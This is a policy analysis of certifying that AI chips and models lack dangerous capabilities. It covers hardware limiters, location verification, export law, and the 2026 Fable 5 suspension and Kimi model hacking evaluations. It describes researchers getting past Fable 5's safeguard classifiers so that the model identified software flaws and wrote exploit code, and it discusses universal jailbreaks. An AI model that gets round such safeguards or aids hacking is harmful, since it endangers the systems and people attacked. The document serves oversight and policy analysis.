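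Limiting the number of chips does little to prevent smaller jobs. Maiwald and colleagues measured the compute needed to recover capabilities removed from their protein models, and even the recovery that needed the most compute would take less than a day on one H100.

### Fixed sets and licences

The RAND report *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) examined two designs that might let a government exempt some chips from export controls.

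In a fixed-set design, each chip communicates at full speed only with a preset group of other chips, and its links to all others are slow. This hinders training because chips that train a model together must constantly combine their results. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters produces about 140 gigabytes of updates. Sending them takes about a third of a second at 450 gigabytes per second, the H100's published speed in each direction. At 1 gigabyte per second it takes over two minutes, and the chips are idle for most of that time. The electricity company could run its model on a fixed set of 32 chips, but buying 300 such sets would not give it a good training cluster. A laboratory could test the limit by connecting chips from different sets and measuring the speed between them. The limit would weaken if developers learned to train large models with less communication,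 which several research groups are trying to do.

Under the other design, offline licensing, a chip stops working unless its owner regularly loads a new licence, a small file that the regulator signs for that particular chip. If the chip disappears from its approved site, the regulator stops issuing licences, and the chip shuts down when the last one expires. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update, and estimates that existing chips with certain fairly common security features could support licensing within a year.

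No commercial AI chip seems to use either design. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to propose a law in 2027 that would require advanced processors to check their licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

### The mining limiter

In February 2021, Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum without affecting games. Gamers were struggling to find graphics cards at the time because miners were buying them. Nvidia said that the chip, its firmware and its driver enforced the limit together.

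About three weeks later, Nvidia accidentally published a test version of the driver that lifted the limit on many cards. It withdrew the driver and in May began putting a stronger limiter on new cards. By August, mining software could reach about 70% of full speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed. That was a little over 14 months after the first limiter went on sale and about a year after the stronger one.

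An export limiter might take longer to defeat than the mining limiter did. The mining limiter had to detect one kind of program among everything a customer might run, while a chip in a fixed set only has to identify the other chips in that set. Inspection is also a greater threat to a company with thousands of unlocked chips than to someone mining at home. But a state that wanted a training cluster could spend far more on the attack than miners who only wanted to earn money faster.

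A certificate for a limiter should state the cost of unlocking the first chip and the cost of unlocking each additional one. Once NiceHash had written its software, unlocking another card cost almost nothing. A limiter that forced attackers to work on every chip by hand would be much better, but even $1,000 of labour per chip would add less than 4% to the $27,000 price of an H200.

### Checking where a chip is

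Location checks don't restrict what the chip can do, but they provide evidence that it is still where the exporter said it would be. Satellite positioning is unsuitable, because the signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the main alternative, which measures delay. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

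d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and t is the time from sending the message to receiving the reply. Suppose that the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be in Malaysia. If the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 900 kilometres away. Hainan Island, in the far south of China, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip is probably much closer than 900 kilometres, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre and cables rarely run straight.

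The check can show that a chip is near the landmark but not that it is far away, because a busy network delays a reply just as distance does. If no reply comes, someone may have smuggled the chip or switched it off. As with hardware attestation, a stolen signing key would defeat the check.

Cost doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates the firmware update might cost under $1 million. The institute also estimates that a global system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

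The closest commercial product is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia introduced as optional. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing, known as "neoclouds", to use it. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the service already monitors more than 100,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says it uses communication delays to assess location, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has published neither a timetable nor its exact method.

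According to Nvidia, the service can cryptographically check a chip's identity and firmware only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation, so for these chips the service has to rely on unverified reports from software on the customer's own server.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some kind of check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress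 has passed that bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed it this time.

The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepts several ways to verify a chip's location: periodic audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that controls the chips, messages from a landmark server, or any other method that the department thinks can do so with significant confidence. The version approved in March 2026 allows a year to introduce the requirement, twice as long as the original bill allowed. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that audits need only be "periodic", which would let an operator prepare for the inspectors. This is a good objection to audits of chips in a data centre, for the same reason that a laboratory should draw its samples at random.

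Legislators also weakened the reporting duty. Under the March text, the department must require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited countries. In a June version from the US House of Representatives (2026), the department's rule "may include" this requirement.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements potentially infeasible. But according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet the requirements. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Still, Nvidia's decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on foreign customers makes the industry's objection harder to believe.

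The two sides also disagree about how much smuggling occurs. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that supports the Act, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 high-performance chips into China in 2024. Nvidia said in October 2026 that the authorities and the media had found only an "insignificant" amount of diversion. Both could be right, because Nvidia was counting only known cases. The Atlantic Council says the Bureau of Industry and Security had a single export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, so a low count is weak evidence that smuggling is rare. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to require ten more staff at the Bureau, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031.

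### Renting instead of buying

A chip can stay in its approved data centre while a company in another country uses it over the internet. The Bureau's rule of November 2026 addresses this with a worldwide end-use control. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to chips with an aggregate TPP (the sum of their individual TPPs) of more than 12 million. The H100 and H200 each have a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit.

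At 40% of peak speed, 757 H100s would take about 14 months to train the grid model and over ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. They could also run 47 copies of the finished model at once. The limit therefore seriously hinders training a large model but only slightly hinders using one.

The rule counts "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads as a single whole, together to stop customers from splitting up a training run. It also covers access through an intermediary. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that exporters may have to check their customers' customers, because a permitted company could train a model for a restricted one.

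The exporter must obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. WilmerHale reads the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of a violation if the data centre can't or won't supply enough information. The National Law Review describes missing information as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. On either reading, missing evidence counts against the sale, whereas an AI laboratory's failure to find a capability usually helps the seller.

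The rule may not survive in full. The Bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, and it had asked Congress for a law giving it the power to regulate it. Congress has not passed one, and WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether the Bureau has the authority for everything in the rule. Data centres that already provide this much access have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

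### What an auditor could learn about remote users

The Atlantic Council concedes that location alone can't establish how somebody is using a chip, and recommends also examining the owners, managers and access controls of the data centre. An independent auditor with access to the data centre could check some claims much better than others:

| Claim | Possible evidence | How well an auditor could check it |
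|---|---|---|
| These chips are in this building | Serial numbers, signed replies from the chips, a visit | Well |
| No customer account used more than 757 H100s | Allocation and billing records, power use | Fairly well, if the operator can't alter the records |
| No restricted company owns the customer | Company registers, bank records | Partly, since it depends on foreign registers |
| The customer isn't passing its access on | Contracts, network traffic, an audit of the customer | Poorly |
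| The chips run only a recommender system | Code inspection, hardware attestation | Well with attestation, otherwise poorly |

The last claim matters because the rule exempts data centres that provide restricted companies with computing only for commercial recommender systems, the programs that rank products or videos for users. The exporter must report the arrangement to the Bureau. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. Hardware attestation could show which program each chip had loaded, if the customer agreed and the auditor understood the program. Without attestation, the auditor would rely mainly on the customer's word.

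Counting chips by account also has a weakness that better hardware can't fix. If five companies with no visible connection each rent 300 H100s for the same hidden client, the total would be nearly twice the limit even if every record of chip use were accurate. Finding the client would take an investigator who can demand bank records, which private laboratories can't do.

### The buyer's objection

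To the buyer, a limiter is a part of the chip that someone else controls, which is what the Chinese regulator suspected the H20 contained. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that compulsory mechanisms could also create new weaknesses. If the exporting state stopped renewing licences during a political dispute, the electricity company's engineers would lose the tool they use to repair the grid's software.

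The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, replies that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch or a geographic lock. A company could still install one voluntarily, and a later law could require one. Foster's proposed licences would come close to requiring one.

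A better reply is to let buyers inspect the mechanism. Nvidia has published the code of the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on customers' servers. The program can read data about the chips but can't change their settings, and customers can examine what it sends. This largely answers the objection for that program, but buyers still can't inspect the chips' firmware and circuits. For those, they have only Nvidia's denial of hidden controls, which it repeated in December 2025.

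In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose adding "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" to AI chips. In the later version of the design, a separate processor monitors the chip and enforces agreed rules, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The system's hardware and software would be open source so that both governments could study them. No AI chip on sale includes such a system.

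Open plans are useful only if the buyer can confirm that the delivered hardware matches them. Putting the limiter on a small separate processor would make this easier, because it could be made with an older manufacturing process, and Puschner and colleagues' inspection worked best on older chips. But the main AI chip would still be closed and far harder to inspect, so verifying the limiter wouldn't prove that the main chip had no hidden shutdown circuit.

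Openness also doesn't determine who may change the rules. The two states could require both signatures for any change, which would protect the buyer from sudden new restrictions but prevent the exporter from reacting quickly to a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes agreements based on verification from those based on rulesets that the hardware applies. Buyers will probably accept verification more readily, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that it could reduce their paperwork by letting them prove they have not diverted their chips. Verification gives the exporter less power, however, because a location check can reveal that a chip has reached a prohibited country but can't switch it off.

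## Cases from 2026: Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The seller of an online model can switch it off anywhere, which a location check can't do to a smuggled chip. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to comply with a US export order. The dispute was about a negative claim, that Fable 5 would not give its users the hacking ability of Mythos 5. Other negative claims concerned two open-weight models from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company. In July, British and American government evaluators reported that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading models at hacking. In October, Moonshot said it had deliberately weakened the hacking ability of the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

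### Fable 5 and its safeguards

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anyone could use Fable 5, and Anthropic said its safeguards kept it from offering any unique offensive capability. Because the two share a model, Anthropic could claim only that the ability was blocked in Fable 5, not that it was absent from the weights.

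The safeguards included trained refusals, later analysis of how people had used the model, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and stop the harmful ones. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than at any earlier launch. This makes the claim harder to test, because a user who gets past a classifier may obtain only something harmless that was inside the margin.

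Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Anthropic expected people to find narrower techniques, and thought someone would probably find a universal one eventually. A certificate based on these tests could have stated that skilled attackers had found no universal jailbreak in the time they had, but not that no jailbreak existed.

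| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order sets up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI companies on new frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The department exempts trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5 |
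| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

### The order of 12 June

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says the order did not explain the security concern in detail, and that by 12 June the government had given the company only verbal evidence.

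Accounts of the report differ on how serious its findings were. Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, summarises press reports that the technique gave access to unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working attacks. Anthropic described the flaws as minor and already known. Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, as saying that the researchers had used the model for work that defenders need. Her opinion is useful because she had read a copy of the findings, though Anthropic chose to show it to her. Amazon would not discuss the details, and the Commerce Department did not immediately comment.

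The government's position is known mainly from the two legal grounds in its letter. The first was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule against exports that risk reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave this concern some factual basis, but says that requiring a licence for every foreign person in the world is unprecedented. The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada went to court to overturn the order.

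According to Mayer Brown, neither ground sets a technical threshold for hacking ability, so no laboratory could have tested whether Fable 5 complied. The firm suggests that the department could instead publish a control in a holding category for new technologies, so every developer would know what level of ability concerns the government.

Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent legal process. The argument about standards is strong, because Anthropic had said at launch that narrow bypasses would exist. But Fable 5 contained all of Mythos 5's abilities, and on 12 June the government may not have known how much further the technique could reach. A short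 suspension to investigate would have been reasonable if the government had explained what it was trying to learn.

The government allowed Mythos 5, the less protected model, back first, through what was in effect an end-use control. On 26 June it exempted trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the model's licence requirement. The partners included American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

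### What the retests established

Anthropic checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

This is good evidence that these particular answers gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about the technique. Succeeding at a task that every model can do doesn't show how much of Mythos 5's ability the technique made available. A better test would apply the technique to attacks that only Mythos 5 can carry out. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos 5, but it doesn't describe such a test.

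Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and says the remaining answers may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. It does not give the number of trials. Showing a block rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials if every attempt is blocked, or 473 if one gets through. The figure also applies only to a technique Anthropic already knew about, and attackers may use a different one.

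When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws, and Anthropic had said that publicly available models could find them without any bypass. The new classifier therefore strengthened the claim about Fable 5 but may have made little difference to what a user could learn. It also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary coding and debugging, which the electricity company's engineers would notice.

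The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the order is harder to understand, because the old safeguards were in place on 12 June. The finding would be more convincing if CAISI reported it directly and included the results.

Nobody seems to have published the Amazon report, the government's own assessment, CAISI's results or the standard that the new safeguards had to meet. A foreign buyer therefore has much less information than a certificate would provide. The buyer knows that the US government objected to the model and then stopped objecting, but not which claim the evaluators tested, how hard they tried to refute it, or what new finding would lead the government to reinstate the order.

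The order may also have discouraged companies from sharing evidence. Ma quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who warned that AI companies might be less willing to discuss possible weaknesses with the government. A certifier depends on sellers to report problems found after the test, and sellers would soon report few of them if every report led to a worldwide suspension.

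### Judging the severity of a bypass

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Fortune (2026) describes the plan as a common scoring system with a shared playbook for responding. The proposal has four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score | The Amazon technique |
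|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts | Low, by Anthropic's comparison |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow target | It works for many kinds of attack | Narrow, according to Anthropic |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt | Unclear |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online | Unclear |

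These criteria would have helped in June by giving the government and Anthropic the same four questions to debate. But Anthropic has not yet said how to combine the scores or which total should lead a government to act. A score can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Discoverability rises when someone posts the technique online, and capability gain falls when other companies release stronger models. The old US exemption for models less powerful than the largest published one had a similar flaw. If all the leading models improve together, each can appear to add little beyond the others, even as the total danger grows.

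The criteria grade known bypasses. They don't help a laboratory estimate the chance that its testers missed one, so they are better suited to deciding when to suspend a certificate than when to issue it. Anthropic has other measures for use after release. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses, has opened a programme for outside researchers to report them, and is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It has also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards. Most of these measures are possible only because Anthropic runs the service.

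### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available online on 16 July 2026 and promised in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI (2026) published a joint evaluation with the UK AI Security Institute. The evaluators concluded that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the leading models, but did not claim that it was incapable of hacking.

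| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, tasks ending in full success | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated company network, steps completed out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Simulated company network, attacks completed | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model must turn the flaw into an attack. According to TechInformed, the benchmark measures 16 stages of progress, the highest being running any code on the target. K3 made some progress but never reached that stage.

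No successes in 41 random tasks means, with 95% confidence, that K3 would fully succeed at no more than about 7% of similar tasks, by the zero-failure bound. A model with the leading group's success rate of 20 in 41 would fail all 41 independent tasks about once in a trillion times. The result is therefore very strong evidence that K3 was behind the leading group, but only moderate evidence that it couldn't build such attacks.

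The 7% limit doesn't rule out successful attacks, because even at that rate an attacker with a long list of known flaws could expect some successes. All 41 tasks concern the same piece of software, so whatever made K3 fail on one task may have made it fail on many others. If the tasks provided only as much information as ten independent ones, the limit would be 26%. The evaluators could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. CAISI's report doesn't mention retraining K3 on successful attacks, which anyone could do once the weights were public.

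The result on the simulated network was clearer, because K3 completed the whole attack once. One success is enough to refute a claim of inability. The result also shows how easily a short test can miss an ability. If K3 succeeds in 10% of attempts, five attempts would all fail 59% of the time, and the evaluators might have reported another zero. An attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

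The network was an easy target in some ways because it had no active defenders, its designers had deliberately left a route through it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial network access. This ability is modest compared with that of the leading models, but many real organisations have such systems.

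K3 attempted all of these attacks with its safeguards in place, whereas the evaluators had to switch off system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. A certificate stating that K3's safeguards blocked hacking would have been wrong even while Moonshot still controlled the service.

Forkast reports that K3's weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 27 July, four days after the evaluation. The evaluation was not a condition of release, and neither government could have stopped a Chinese company from publishing its model. The licence lets people modify K3 and distribute the result. The Decoder quotes the UK institute's warning that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

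The security company Irregular later tested its own copy of the model. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had tested to complete a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. K3 had no verified success on a harder set that requires new research on real targets. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on CyScenarioBench, but closed models began to solve it a few months later. Laboratories should therefore not skip a test merely because last year's models all failed it.

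### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the filtered training data

On 23 October, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with substantially more computing used in the later stages of training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily during this work. It traced the rise to security material mixed into the general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

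According to The Indian Express, the company said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It did not claim that the result was harmless. The announcement came a week after China proposed a ban on exporting malicious-code technology, though the draft would largely exempt published weights.

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model must exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It passes a task if it runs its own code on the target within three attempts. The scores below come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and from a table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

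| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, unfiltered version | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The filtered model still completes 81% of real attacks, so it clearly has the capability. Further training raised the unfiltered version's score by 57 points, and filtering removed fewer than 10 of those points, about a sixth of the gain. An attacker who needs a score of 81% or lower would spend nothing on recovering the capability.

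Even the reduction is uncertain. All five scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, which suggests that the test has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, the filtered version solved two fewer than the unfiltered one. If the two versions were equally good and their results independent, the filtered version would score at least this much lower by chance about a third of the time with 21 tasks, and about 18% of the time with 42. The filter may well have had a real effect, but this test is too small to establish how large it was.

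One likely reason for the modest effect is that Moonshot filtered late. O'Brien and colleagues removed biology text before training began, whereas K3.1 Pro started from a model that could already complete a third of the attacks. By Maier's account, the filter covered only the later stages of training, so it could not remove what K3 had learned earlier. Another likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

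Moonshot still deserves credit for the comparison. Developers rarely report how a model would have scored without a safety measure, and Maier suggests that other developers could be asked for the same figures. Before accepting any claim of removal, an exporting state could reasonably require these figures, the number of tasks, and the cost of retraining the filtered model to match the unfiltered one.

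### Behind the frontier, but downloadable

Moonshot's narrower claim, that K3.1 Pro does not extend the frontier of hacking ability, has more support. In the table that IT之家 reprints, the model scores 74.7% on ExploitBench, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 83%, Opus 5.5 at 91% and GPT-6 Astra at 100%. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is also behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On the company's own test, filtering moved K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek's open model to just below it.

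But K3.1 Pro's 74.7% is more than double the 32% that K3 scored in the July evaluation. The comparison is rough, because Moonshot and the government evaluators may have run the benchmark differently. It still suggests that the July evaluation was a poor guide to what K3 could do after three months of retraining by a well-equipped company. Few criminals could afford that much training, but they haven't needed it since November, when Moonshot published the retrained model.

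Being slightly behind the frontier also matters less for a downloadable model. An attacker with a private copy of K3.1 Pro doesn't have to get past an online model's classifiers or risk losing an account. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts K3.1 Pro only a few points below Mythos 5 on a key benchmark, despite the filtering. In June the US government required a licence for any foreign access to Mythos 5, and less than five months later anyone could download a model that came close to it on at least that benchmark.

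Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, including organisations with old software that nobody else inspects. The electricity company is an example, since it could run K3.1 Pro on its own machines and get proof that a suspected flaw was real. This benefit is a reason to accept the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes that the licence allows anyone to fine-tune and redistribute them. No outside laboratory seems to have published a test of the model's hacking ability by early December. IT之家 reports an independent ranking based on more than 17,500 user sessions, but it covers work, programming and chat, not hacking.

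A laboratory with enough chips could now check the 81% score on its own tasks. The compressed weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes, so the laboratory would need at least 18 H100s to hold them, which is well within a government's budget. To check the 90.5% score, it would also need access to the unfiltered version from Moonshot. Moonshot could provide that access without handing over a copy by letting the laboratory run both models in an enclave, on the same tasks and with the same number of attempts.

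## How certificates of absence have fared for other goods

The AI cases of 2026 are too recent for anyone to know which of their negative claims will prove true. Governments have relied on similar claims about plants, nuclear material, car exhaust and medical implants for decades, and in several cases the truth later came out. These older cases give a rough idea of how such claims go wrong and how people find out.

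### Plant-health certificates

Most plants and plant products that cross a border travel with a phytosanitary certificate, in which the exporting country declares them free from pests that the importing country has named in advance. The International Plant Protection Convention's standard *Phytosanitary certificates* (IPPC, 2022) allows only a technically qualified public officer to sign one. The signer therefore works for the government of the exporting country, which usually wants the sale to go ahead. The importing country can check the goods when they arrive.

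The officer certifies only that the goods are "considered to be free from" the named pests. According to the standard, this means officials believe the pests are absent, based on procedures that will sometimes miss one. The exporting country can limit how long the certificate is valid, because goods may become infested in storage. It can also choose whether to include a statement about its financial liability.

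Inspecting a sample from each consignment is a weak basis for a certificate if few of the goods are infested. *Commodity risk assessment of Citrus L. fruits from Israel for Thaumatotibia leucotreta*, a study of a moth whose larvae live inside fruit, describes inspectors examining at least 100 fruits. If 1% of the fruit is infested, an inspector who recognises every case will still find none in a sample of 100 fruits 37% of the time.

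A country can instead certify that the area where the plants grew is free of a pest. IPPC's *Draft revision of ISPM 4* (2023), finalized as *Requirements for the establishment of pest free areas* (2024), sets out the requirements. The country's plant-health agency names the pest, maps the area, surveys it regularly and controls which plants may enter. If mountains or water don't isolate the area well enough, the agency adds a buffer zone in which it keeps the pest's numbers low. After an outbreak, it suspends the pest-free status of the affected part and restores it only when the area meets criteria it set beforehand. While an area has pest-free status, an importing country should demand no further measures against that pest.

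For an AI model, the equivalent of a pest-free area is a controlled training process with records of everything that went in. This is useful evidence, but it proves less than it does for fruit, because a model may work out attacks that nobody taught it.

American inspectors have measured how often certified plants are infested. In 2009, ordinary port inspections found pests in 3.3% of shipments of 24 common kinds of live plant, most of which need a certificate to enter the country. The same inspectors examined a random sample of 996 such shipments more thoroughly and found pests in 11.9%. *Pest risk assessment of Radopholus similis for the EU territory* therefore estimates that ordinary inspection detects about 28% of infested shipments. It also cites a British study in which border inspectors caught about half of the strawberry plants infected with a particular fungus. The certificates may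 not have covered some of the pests the American inspectors found, but even the thorough inspection would have missed pests that left no visible signs.

Certificates for other goods have done much better. The Israeli citrus study counts 7 to 15 interceptions per 8,000 consignments at the EU border, or less than 0.2%. *Effectiveness of the International Phytosanitary Standard ISPM No. 15* reports that US inspectors found quarantine insects in the wooden packaging of 50 out of 34,981 consignments, or 0.14%. Most of that packaging carried a mark showing that the wood had been heated or fumigated, which kills pests an inspector would not see. But these are detection rates, and insects inside wood are easy to miss.

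The certificates depend on inspections before export, but the sensitivity of those inspections is largely unknown. *Pest risk assessment of Eotetranychus lewisi for the EU territory* found no survey that measured it, and had to assume that exporters' inspections were as good as importers'. The sensitivity of AI laboratories' tests is also largely unknown. The American method of re-examining a random sample more thoroughly would suit these laboratories, because a second laboratory could retrain a few of the certified models with a much larger budget.

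The EU relies on its own checks as well as the certificate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2389* (2022) requires border officials to check every consignment by default. The rate falls only for goods that average at least 200 consignments a year, with at least 600 checked over three years and fewer than 1% found infested in each year. Officials must check 1% of rose consignments from Ecuador and 75% of those from Zambia. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1101* (2026) raised the rate for Colombian roses after officials found pests, and returned American citrus to full checks because too few consignments had arrived.

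An AI developer that releases a few models a year could never build such a record, so an importer following the EU's approach would test every model. The EU also never reduces checks on plants intended for planting. A pest on a growing plant can spread from wherever the buyer plants it, much as people can copy and retrain a downloaded model.

### Nuclear safeguards and Iraq's secret programme

Before 1991, Iraq appeared to be complying with its nuclear obligations. It had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use such material only for peaceful purposes. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year and accounted for the declared uranium.

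After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. With help from a defector and aerial photographs, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter. The IAEA's finding about the declared material had been broadly correct, but it did not show that Iraq had no weapons programme.

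A government would make the same mistake with AI if it took a certificate for one model as evidence about everything the seller had built.

In 1997 the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and more sites. Inspectors can visit some undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces for dust, which can contain traces of enriched uranium years after work with it has stopped. Where a state has both this protocol and a full safeguards agreement, the agency may draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that *all* nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities.

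IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* explains how it gets there. The agency must have completed its evaluations and dealt with any anomalies, and it must have found no indication of any of the following:

- diversion of declared material from peaceful use
- undeclared production or processing at declared sites
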